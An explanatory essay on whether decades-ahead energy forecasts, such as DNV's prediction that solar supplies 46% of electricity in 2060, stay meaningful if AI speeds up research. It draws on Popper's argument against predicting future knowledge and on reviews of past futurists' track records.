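# Can technology be forecast decades ahead if AI speeds up research? The case of energy

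## What long-range technology forecasts say, and why AI might upset them

A long-range technology forecast predicts when a technology will arrive, what it will cost, or how much of a market it will win, ten or more years ahead. Such forecasts matter a great deal in energy because a power station or transmission line that opens this year may still be running in 2060. Forecasters mostly extend past trends, which works as long as whatever drove the trend continues at roughly the same pace. If AI comes to do much of the world's research and engineering, that pace could change, and some people conclude that forecasts for the middle of the century are now meaningless.

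DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies and advises on industrial safety, publishes a yearly forecast of the world's energy system. In the 2026 edition, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to become largest global contributor to electricity mix from 2031*, solar panels supply 46% of the world's electricity in 2060 and wind turbines another 31%. A sceptic might object that these percentages can't be taken seriously because AI will have transformed energy technology by then, perhaps by making fusion cheap or by finding something that has no name today. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and nobody yet sells electricity from it. Whether the objection holds depends on exactly what DNV has claimed.

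### Power, energy and cost

Power is the rate at which a device delivers or uses energy. Its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a heater that draws 1,000 watts (one kilowatt) for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. A megawatt is a thousand kilowatts, a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt is a thousand gigawatts.

A plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver, in watts. Its output is the energy it delivers over some period, in watt-hours. DNV forecasts 28.1 terawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2060, which would yield about 246,000 terawatt-hours if every panel ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year. But DNV expects 84,000 terawatt-hours from all sources together, with solar supplying 46% of that, or about 38,600. The average panel therefore delivers about 16% of its theoretical maximum, a ratio called the capacity factor,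 because of night, cloud and low sun. For small nuclear reactors, DNV's *Energy Transition Outlook 2025* (2025) gives a capacity factor above 90%. A gigawatt of these reactors would therefore produce far more electricity in a year than a gigawatt of solar, so a technology's share of capacity can differ greatly from its share of output.

Costs also come in two units. Capital cost is the price of building a plant, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity. Levelised cost is roughly the lifetime cost of building and running the plant divided by its lifetime output, in dollars per kilowatt-hour.

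### Five kinds of statement

People who argue about the energy system of 2060 tend to confuse five kinds of statement, and AI threatens some more than others.

One kind of forecast gives a date of arrival. A newspaper column, The National's *Our children in 2100 will inherit today's energy decisions* (2025), predicts practical fusion reactors by the 2040s, if not earlier. Fusion for Energy, the European Union's fusion agency, counted 83 fusion devices operating, under construction or planned among the five leading actors, 42 of them active. But its *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) reports that no device yet combines high performance with the duration, repeatability and integrated technologies that a power plant needs. By "practical", a forecaster could mean that a machine does all this, that a plant sells electricity, or that fusion becomes cheaper than its rivals, and decades might separate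 these milestones. Predicted dates for fusion have also slipped so often that people joke about a "fusion constant", meaning that fusion is always 30 years away. *Is Fusion Too Late?* (2025), by Spitzer, Pelzer and colleagues, mentions the joke but reports that expert estimates of the remaining wait have fallen from over fifty years in the early 2000s to about twenty in the 2020s. These estimates imply that the expected date has moved from the 2050s or later to the 2040s.

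A forecast of a technology's cost or performance doesn't have to specify how that level will be reached. DNV's 2023 edition put the levelised cost of solar power at $0.021 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, with capital cost falling from $870 to $560 per kilowatt, as reported in pv magazine's *Solar PV LCOE expected to slide to $0.021/kWh by 2050, DNV says* (2023). The saving could come from silicon, a new material or robots that bolt panels to frames. The forecast does depend on the assumed rate of decline. In its 2025 edition, DNV has the levelised cost of solar falling about 5% a year for the rest of this decade, 3% a year in the 2030s and under 1% a year in the 2050s, after an average of 8% a year over the past ten years. If the 8% decline continued to 2060, the cost would fall to about a twentieth of today's, so even a forecaster who starts from the trend has to judge how long it will last.

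DNV's 46% is a market share, so it depends on the rest of the system as well as on solar power. Solar could become far cheaper than DNV expects and still miss 46% if fusion became cheaper still, or if demand grew faster than solar could be installed. Policy and grids also matter. In DNV's model, Europe would have 16% more solar capacity in 2035 if its grids were not congested. Of the five kinds, this looks the most exposed to surprise, because a change anywhere in the system can move it. The figure barely changed between the last two editions (it was 47% in 2025), but that suggests the method is steady, not that the forecast is accurate.

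Some limits on technology are physical and will hold at any date, however intelligent the designer. For example, no solar panel will ever deliver more energy than the sunlight that falls on it, which in full sun is about one kilowatt per square metre. Other limits are assumptions made by forecasters. Spitzer and colleagues list studies that cap fusion at 50 gigawatts in Europe by 2100, or at 2 gigawatts of new plant per region per year. These caps are guesses about how fast an industry can build, though they are easily mistaken for physical limits, and AI might make them wrong.

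Finally, conditional forecasts predict what happens if a stated condition holds. Spitzer and colleagues reviewed two decades of studies and found estimates of fusion's share of electricity by the end of the century ranging from 0.1% to 80%. The studies' differing conditions help explain this range. In one study, fusion arrives in 2050 and supplies up to 80% of the world's electricity by 2100 if nothing limits construction, but only around 20% if the world can add no more than 100 gigawatts a year. A ten-year delay in its arrival reduces its contribution by roughly a tenth, and a twenty-year delay by more than half. In Spitzer and colleagues' own model of Europe, capital cost matters more than arrival date. At high capital cost, fusion makes up less than 1% of capacity at the end of the century, while at competitive cost it can pass 800 gigawatts even after a moderate delay.

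A conditional forecast also differs from a plan worked out backwards from a goal. The International Energy Agency publishes both. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear capacity or generation in energy scenarios* explains that two of the agency's scenarios project forward from a set of starting conditions, giving 647 and 874 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2050. A third works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050 and gives 1,017 gigawatts. Only the first two could be wrong as predictions, since the third describes one route to a target.

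DNV's forecast that solar will supply 46% of electricity in 2060 assumes that nothing radically new takes over first. In its statement of method, *About the Energy Transition Outlook*, DNV says it models the continued development of proven technology and leaves out uncertain breakthroughs. Sceptics who bring up AI are questioning that assumption, and DNV partly agrees. In the 2025 edition, it treats 2060 as the furthest year for which detailed modelling is still useful, accepts that breakthroughs such as AI are more likely to transform energy by 2060 than by 2050, and places fusion at the tail end of probability.

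### When a forecast means something

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it looks. DNV's 2026 forecast for 2060 has a horizon of 34 years. The same edition predicts that solar will be the largest source of electricity from 2031, while the research firm BloombergNEF predicts 2032, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to dominate ‘electricity-led era’ of the future*. Their agreement to within a year about an event five or six years away is little evidence of how well either can forecast 34 years ahead.

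DNV's 46% is a point forecast, meaning a single number. A distributional forecast gives probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as a hypothetical 10% chance that solar's share ends below 20%, an 80% chance that it lands between 20% and 65%, and a 10% chance that it goes higher. DNV deliberately gives a single number because it believes a range of scenarios often confuses readers. Its competitor Wood Mackenzie's *As the World Reaches a Fork in the Transition Road* (2026) instead sets four alternative scenarios around a base case that the firm considers most likely, with warming between 1.5°C and 3°C. Scenarios become a distributional forecast only when someone assigns each a probability. Without probabilities, a reader can't tell whether a scenario has a one-in-three chance of happening or a one-in-fifty chance. The distinction matters a good deal to a forecaster worried about AI, because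 only a distributional forecast can include the chance that AI upsets everything.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to estimate fusion's probability of success from the money that governments and companies invest in it. They assumed that investors spend up to the expected value of success. The implied probability is then *p* = *I* / *V*, where *I* is the investment and *V* is the savings that working fusion plants would bring to Europe's energy system. For instance, with €42 billion of investment by 2035, savings of €210 billion would imply a probability of 20%. Most of their cases gave a probability below 20%. These estimates deserve some suspicion because private investors collect only part of what society saves, so they may hold back even when they are confident, and governments fund research for many reasons besides expected return. Spitzer also works for Marvel Fusion, a company with a stake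 in how people value the technology.

These forecasts are meaningful if someone can score them once their dates have come, and if the forecaster does better than a naive guess over many forecasts.

The Brier score is a common way to score probability forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2050, the score is 0.2² = 0.04 if none does and 0.8² = 0.64 if one does. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25 either way. For a point forecast, the simplest baseline is no change. Solar supplied about 10% of the world's electricity in 2025, by DNV's count, so DNV's forecast of 46% in 2060 will be more accurate than that baseline if the true share is above 28%, the midpoint. A baseline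 that extends solar's recent growth in a straight line would be harder to beat.

These tests rule out some forecasts immediately. "Practical fusion by the 2040s" can't be scored until someone defines "practical". A prediction that fusion's share will lie between 0.1% and 80% can hardly fail, so it is nearly useless. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Under these tests, the sceptic's complaint that AI makes long-range forecasts meaningless becomes the claim that no forecaster, even one who has thought hard about AI, will beat the naive guess. That is a much stronger claim than that DNV's number will probably be wrong.

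### AI acceleration

AI acceleration means faster research and engineering because AI does much of the work. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes one common picture of its size, in which growth speeds up tenfold and a century of technological progress fits into a decade. If such a speed-up began in 2030, the thirty years to 2060 would hold three hundred years of progress at the present pace. DNV would then be like someone in 1726 trying to forecast today's electricity supply, a century and a half before the first public power stations. Epoch AI cautions, however, that measures of overall growth are a poor guide to when any particular technology will arrive.

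In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, predicts that vast numbers of superhuman AI agents "will likely invent new technologies radically faster than humans could on ...", including more powerful successors to themselves. She thinks that within a year or two they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule).

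Epoch AI divides the argument into two claims. The first is that once AI does all the work of AI research, AI systems will quickly become far more capable than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these systems could build the radical technologies within a couple of years. This assumes that a shortage of very able workers is the main thing holding technology back. Epoch AI regards that assumption as an open question and wants researchers to estimate the difficulty of particular technologies one at a time.

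Cotra predicts how soon superhuman agents will develop certain technologies once the agents exist, so she does not name a calendar year. She also does not predict that those technologies will take over a market. A working fusion reactor in a laboratory would not change solar's share of electricity. For fusion to upset DNV's forecast of 46%, people or machines would have to build thousands of reactors.

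The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes the opposing view. He argues that adoption happens at human speed, and that slow adoption also slows invention because AI now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. Factories that switched to electric power had to change how they organised work before they saw the benefit. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on this view, describes how inventions lead to products, which people and firms then choose to use, which in turn leads to changes in organisations, laws and norms. Each step depends on the one before, and the whole process takes decades. Narayanan also cites figures from the early spread of chatbots. When about 40% of American adults used generative AI, it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This is decent evidence about how people take up a new tool, but weaker evidence about a world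 in which AI agents run the firms and operate the machinery, with no staff to retrain.

Solar panels make up only 18% of the capital cost of an average large solar plant, according to DNV. Nearly all the rest goes on installation labour, frames, inverters and other equipment, and the grid connection. If AI made panels free, the plant would cost 18% less, plus whatever more efficient panels saved on labour and frames. In the United States, the median wait for a grid connection grew from under two years in 2008 to five years in 2022, and better panels would not shorten it. Most large solar plants do start up within a year of the final decision to invest, though.

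## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

People doubted long-range forecasts well before AI became a reason to. Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, made the best-known argument against them in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. If he was right, DNV might not be justified in forecasting the electricity supply of 2060, with or without AI.

### Popper's argument

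By "historicism" Popper meant an approach to social science that aims to predict history by finding the laws or trends beneath it. His main target was Marxism, whose followers held that science had shown that capitalism must give way to socialism. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay in which Vaden Masrani defends Popper, reproduces the argument from the preface. It has five steps:

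1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The first two steps are premises, and the third follows from them. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates this inference with Thomas Malthus, who used the best knowledge of his day to predict that a growing population would soon face mass starvation. Malthus was wrong because he could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population.

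Popper called the second step decisive, and his reason for it was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who knew today what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery, so physicists could not be the first to make it in 2040.

He found this convincing but admitted it was not a logical proof. He published a formal proof in *The Open Universe* (1982) and credited the technique to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, quotes his conclusion that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

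Suppose a laboratory's computer will finish a calculation on Friday that settles which of two alloys lasts longer inside a fusion reactor. To give the answer on Monday, the computer would have to work it out by Monday, which would be making the discovery earlier rather than predicting it. The same is true of any reliable shortcut. A faster computer elsewhere could find the answer before the laboratory does, but that wouldn't predict what the two computers together will find. Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. An AI system would face the same limit, because if it could fully describe the best power plants of 2060, it would already have designed them.

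Popper accepted that some prediction is possible, but he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). He thought that scientists mostly make the conditional kind, and that they can turn one into a prophecy only if they also know that the condition holds. Over long periods this works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, as the solar system very nearly is. Astronomers can therefore say that Halley's Comet will return in mid-2061, a year after the date of DNV's forecast. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so Popper saw no reason to think that anyone could predict revolutions the way astronomers predict eclipses.

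He accepted that economists could test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. He also limited his conclusion to historical developments "to the extent" that the growth of knowledge may influence them. This limit matters to forecasters because the influence of new knowledge varies widely. Everyone who will be over 40 in 2060 is already alive, so new knowledge can change their number only by changing how many die before then. The efficiency of the best solar panel in 2060, by contrast, depends almost entirely on new knowledge.

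### Inventing the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre retold one of Popper's examples in *After Virtue* (1981). A man in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The man struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done so. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept makes no sense, since the prediction has to contain the concept.

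MacIntyre included the word "radically" to answer an objection. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone built an aeroplane, but anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can put the two ideas together. MacIntyre counted this as new but not radically new. By that standard, a fusion power station is not radically new either, because physicists have known for decades what fusion is and engineers know how to make electricity from heat. The wheel story applies to the other thing that a sceptic might expect from AI, an energy source that has no name today. It doesn't prevent a forecaster from discussing when fusion will arrive.

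MacIntyre offered a second argument, from mathematics. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough to include arithmetic, whether the statement has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no computer program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This doesn't follow. Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gets every statement right, but MacIntyre's program would only have to pick out the statements that will be proved in those ten years. Mathematicians can also produce only proofs of limited length in that time, and a computer could in principle search through all of those. The program would then be finding the proofs before the mathematicians did, which supports Popper's point but doesn't depend on Church's theorem.

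MacIntyre named three more sources of unpredictability. People cannot predict the outcome of decisions they have not yet made, rivals try to be unpredictable to one another, and trivial accidents, such as the molehill that killed William III, can have large effects. But he also listed things that make social life predictable, including statistical regularities that hold even when nobody knows their cause. For example, putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely, which is close to what people expect from AI acceleration.

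### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, took up Popper's argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A Times Higher Education review, also titled *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes his distinction between prediction and prophecy. A forecast is a prediction if it follows rationally from present knowledge, and a prophecy if the forecaster fails to imagine what others will learn later. The blogger noah gives an example in *The Unknowable Future*. In 1894, a few years before relativity and quantum mechanics, the physicist Albert Michelson declared that physicists had found all the more important fundamental laws and were very unlikely ever to replace them.

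Pessimists and optimists can both prophesy. Malthus did so when he assumed that farming would not improve, and a forecaster who promises fusion by 2045, certain that AI will solve it, is prophesying too. Deutsch is an optimist who believes that people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit once they know how. But in a passage of the book reproduced in *The Principle of Optimism*, he describes optimism as a way of explaining failure, not a way of prophesying success.

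Deutsch also makes a claim that would undermine forecasting far more than anything in Popper's preface. He argues that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can predict that outcome "or the probability of an outcome". If he is right, forecasting a range of probabilities instead of a single result gains nothing. An estimated 20% chance that a fusion plant will sell electricity by 2050 would have no better basis than a predicted date for the first sale.

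Deutsch is right that nobody has a theory from which to derive the 20%, but forecasters can get probabilities from records. If they found that one in ten energy technologies with a working prototype had gone on to win a large market within thirty years, they could start from 10% for the next prototype and adjust. Over many forecasts, they could use the Brier score to check whether they were doing better than someone who knew nothing. Deutsch could reply that a record is a guide only while new technologies develop roughly as old ones did. Popper, who denied that past regularities ever justify a belief about the future, would have agreed. The objection seems too strict for ordinary decades, since it would also rule out insurers' use of past records to estimate risks. It is much stronger against forecasts about a period of AI acceleration, because nobody has a record of one.

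### Testing the second step

Popper claimed that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that he made this true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. But the definition doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam will include any questions the class can't answer.

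This criticism of Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic is fair, but it makes little difference in practice. According to the same article, things we don't know now will probably influence history. Science has surprised people for centuries, and it would be very odd if it stopped. But when Popper's defenders rely on this, they extend a past pattern into the future, as forecasters do. The philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz, who reconstructed Popper's argument in the journal *Synthese* in 2004 and defended it against some critics, nevertheless concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism. One possible reason is that anyone who uses the argument to rule out a forecast for 2060 must make a long-range forecast of their own, that knowledge will keep growing and shaping history until then.

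Mises Wire also mentions, but does not develop, the point that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. This objection seems to me more useful to a forecaster, because someone can know a good deal about a future discovery without knowing its content.

The philosopher Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that the more detail a forecast contains, the less secure it is. Someone looking at a tree might estimate its height at about 25 feet, feel quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the best solar panels of 2045 will convert more sunlight than today's, less confident of a particular efficiency, and close to guessing about the material.

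Popper and MacIntyre argue specifically that the content of a discovery cannot be predicted. Rescher adds that earlier scientists often lacked the concepts even to understand later discoveries; Aristotle, for example, would have lacked those needed to understand modern genetics.

Predicting that someone will solve a known problem is much easier than predicting the solution, because a forecaster can state the problem in today's terms. Fusion researchers can say what a power plant must do without knowing which design will do it. They can't be sure when a design will succeed, since that depends on experiments whose results nobody has yet.

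A forecaster doesn't need to identify future discoveries to predict how fast a cost will fall. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and the cost of solar power may be similarly predictable if it depends on many small improvements. This approach fails when one discovery matters more than all the others combined, and Rescher argues that the most important innovations tend to be the least predictable.

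Some things will stay the same whatever people discover. Popper's example of a scientific law was the conservation of energy, which he restated as the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. He regarded all laws as provisional, so even this one could turn out to be false, but it has survived far more testing than any forecast. The danger is in treating a weaker belief as a law. Nuclear power stations now tap a great deal of subatomic energy, but Rescher recalls that Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, once thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount to tap.

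### Laws and trends

Masrani was replying to Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had argued that Popper's conclusion can't be true in the everyday sense of "predict". Daniel said that social, economic and technological development would all be unpredictable by Popper's standard, yet nobody thinks we should stop planning for them. His main example was climate change. People make useful forecasts of the climate in 2100, so he thought forecasting advanced AI might be harder but not different in kind.

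Masrani answers that forecasting AI differs from forecasting the climate because climate scientists rely on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, which hold everywhere and always. People who forecast AI rely on trends that eventually stop, such as the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Each of them is partly right. Climate scientists can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which depends on the future cost of solar panels, batteries and perhaps fusion. Forecasts of the climate in 2100 therefore usually assume a path of emissions and use physical laws to work out the result. Popper allowed this kind of conditional prediction, and planners find it useful even though nobody can predict the emissions with confidence.

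Energy forecasters rarely have a physical law to rely on. Wright's law, under which unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, is a trend despite its name. Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to notice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected that a trend itself needs an explanation and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. If solar costs fell recently because factories repeatedly doubled their cumulative output, the fall should slow once doublings take longer. If the fall came mainly from research, faster research could speed it up. A forecaster who doesn't know which explanation is right can't say how AI will affect the trend.

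A published forecast can also change the conditions it depends on. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to destroy them, and act to prevent it. Likewise, a European government might read in DNV's outlook that congested grids will hold back solar power and decide to build more power lines. McDonough finds one historicist who escapes Popper's argument, the German writer Oswald Spengler, but he claimed to feel the destiny of civilisations and did not try to derive it scientifically, so DNV can hardly defend its figures in the same way.

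In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (2021) discussed which kinds of prediction remain possible. He considered where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" and in what sense people can study the long-run future in a falsifiable way. Falsifiability was Popper's test of a scientific theory, so a forecaster who says in advance what would count as failure at least partly meets his standard.

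### What survives in energy forecasting

Popper's argument weakens forecasts of market share the most. Solar's share in 2060, which DNV puts at 46%, depends on what people will learn about every competing source of electricity, including any that nobody has thought of. It also depends on decisions that governments and companies have not yet made, so MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability apply.

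DNV can defend the figure by saying it holds only if nothing radically new takes over. Popper would have allowed such a conditional forecast, but he would have asked what counts as radically new. He accused Marxists of rescuing their theory from failed predictions by adding assumptions afterwards. If solar reached only 25% in 2060, DNV could do the same by calling whatever had displaced it radically new, unless it had defined the term beforehand.

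The argument also seriously weakens predictions of when a technology will arrive. Nobody can work out the year in which fusion will become practical, because that would require the results of experiments that nobody has done. A probability for each decade is still useful unless Deutsch is right about probabilities, which can be tested by scoring a large number of them against what happens.

The argument is weaker against forecasts of cost or performance, though these are only as good as the forecaster's understanding of what drives the trend. It hardly affects claims about physical limits, provided that the limits follow from well-tested laws and not from an eminent scientist's opinion.

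Conditional forecasts can also withstand Popper's objection, though some are safer than others. Spitzer and colleagues reported a 20% share for fusion that assumed both an arrival date and a cap on yearly construction, so much of the result was arithmetic. If they had assumed only the arrival date, the forecast would have depended on how quickly people learn to build reactors, and Popper's objection would have applied.

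### When knowledge grows faster

Popper's 1957 argument does not depend on how fast knowledge grows, and it would apply just as well if AI systems did all the research. MacIntyre imagined computers that learn, compete and make decisions, and concluded that they would be no better than people at predicting radically new ideas or the outcome of decisions they had not yet made.

Faster research would make the argument matter sooner for a particular forecast. Suppose present knowledge is a decent guide to some technology until researchers have made thirty years' worth of progress at today's pace. Without AI acceleration, a forecast made in 2026 would stay useful until 2056. If research became ten times faster in 2030, four years' worth of that progress would already have happened, and the other twenty-six would take 2.6 years, so the forecast would go out of date in 2032.

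The thirty-year figure is invented, and nobody can calculate the true one. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the earth, but as Rescher points out, nobody knows how much knowledge remains undiscovered. The figure would also differ from one forecast to another. No amount of research changes a physical limit, and more research could make a forecast about a known problem more reliable. If a forecaster thinks that engineers will probably solve the remaining problems of fusion by 2060, a tenfold increase in research ought to make that more likely, but it would also be harder to guess what the reactor will look like or whether anyone will still want one.

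## How well past long-range forecasts have done

Deutsch claims that nobody can put a probability on an outcome that depends on future knowledge. Past forecasts can partly test this claim, since many people published forecasts for the year 2000 or 2020. If forecasters regularly did better than a naive guess, Deutsch would be wrong, at least for ordinary decades. But few of them wrote their forecasts in a form that anyone can score.

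### Forecasts too vague to score

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence of how well forecasts made ten or more years ahead had done. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of such forecasts, paid for another, and concluded that he could learn little from any of these studies.

Some of the old forecasts he collected are clear enough to check. One from 1972 put the carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. One from 1967 predicted that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that the forecaster must have meant nuclear power, and the whole world had only about 350,000 megawatts of nuclear power in 2000. But nobody can score a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts"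 would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because the forecaster didn't say how accurate they had to be. Another forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count.

Even a precisely worded forecast is hard to judge if the forecaster gave no probability. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence but badly if they claimed 90%. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely gave a number. They also rarely left a baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time, so it is hard to know whether a correct forecast was impressive or obvious.

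The best-designed studies mostly cover shorter horizons. Philip Tetlock, who studies political judgement, asked experts questions with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget, so that he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. The forecasts looked one to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year ones had come due when he published in 2005. He concluded that experts' accuracy declined toward chance by five years out, and people often cite this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Elections and wars may also be harder to predict than whether the cost of a technology will keep falling.

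### *The Year 2000*

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Eight experts separately rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

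Cheap worldwide communication and the widespread business use of computers were among the best-rated forecasts. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and generating power. Elsewhere in the book, Kahn and Wiener suspected that in the 1980s and 1990s utilities would widely build fast-breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn, but hardly any did.

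Kahn and Wiener may well have known a lot about technology, but they were far too confident in their forecasts. Getting 45 out of 100 right might be respectable for difficult predictions, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 to come true. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have given everything on the first list a probability above 83%. If they had given each of those 100 predictions a probability of 90%, their average Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

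### Two verdicts on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Critics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), which reported a study he had commissioned from Arb Research on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their fiction rather than for having been right.

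Arb collected about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, extracted every technology prediction it could find, and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The results below are for predictions 30 or more years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous | Share correct, counting ambiguous as wrong |
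|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thought the forecasting records of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were mediocre at worst. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their phones to study documents. Clarke did well on communications satellites, but in 1960 he imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right.

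Arb also picked out the six Asimov predictions that were difficult, tied to a date and purely about technology, and five of them were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence of skill, though one would expect most difficult predictions to fail.

Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people he already thought good or bad. Most had been too vague to score or had made predictions for dates still to come. Among those with enough precise predictions, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

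Kurzweil is the only person in both reviews, and his record is the most relevant here because he based his predictions on the idea that technological progress keeps speeding up. Karnofsky relied on two studies of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, false and weakly false predictions outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one, and 52% were fully false. Kurzweil claims 86% accuracy. A supporter cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia to defend that figure, but Luu checked the same list and found 7% accuracy.

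Part of this gap comes from how the two scored predictions. Karnofsky counted a "weakly true" prediction as a hit, while Luu gave credit only for what came true as written and called Karnofsky's approach "rounding up".

Judges also disagree about individual predictions. In Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), several people rated 105 predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The standard deviation of the ratings for each prediction averaged 0.97, where 0 means complete agreement and 2 means that half chose each extreme. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay singled it out as debatable. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after the prediction, so it was wrong only if "space travel" meant more than orbiting the Earth.

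In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had language models repeat part of the exercise on one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The models found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and gave seven of them the same score as Arb. Where the scores differed, the models' were usually harsher.

The larger disagreement is about why to study the record. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people make non-obvious predictions that often come true. He argued that if forecasts about AI are as good as Asimov's, they have perhaps an even chance of being right, which is reason enough to prepare. Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work. By that standard, a method that fails nine times in ten is bad, even if the tenth prediction is brilliant. Both views are reasonable, but someone deciding whether to build a power station needs probabilities, and neither set of futurists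 gave any.

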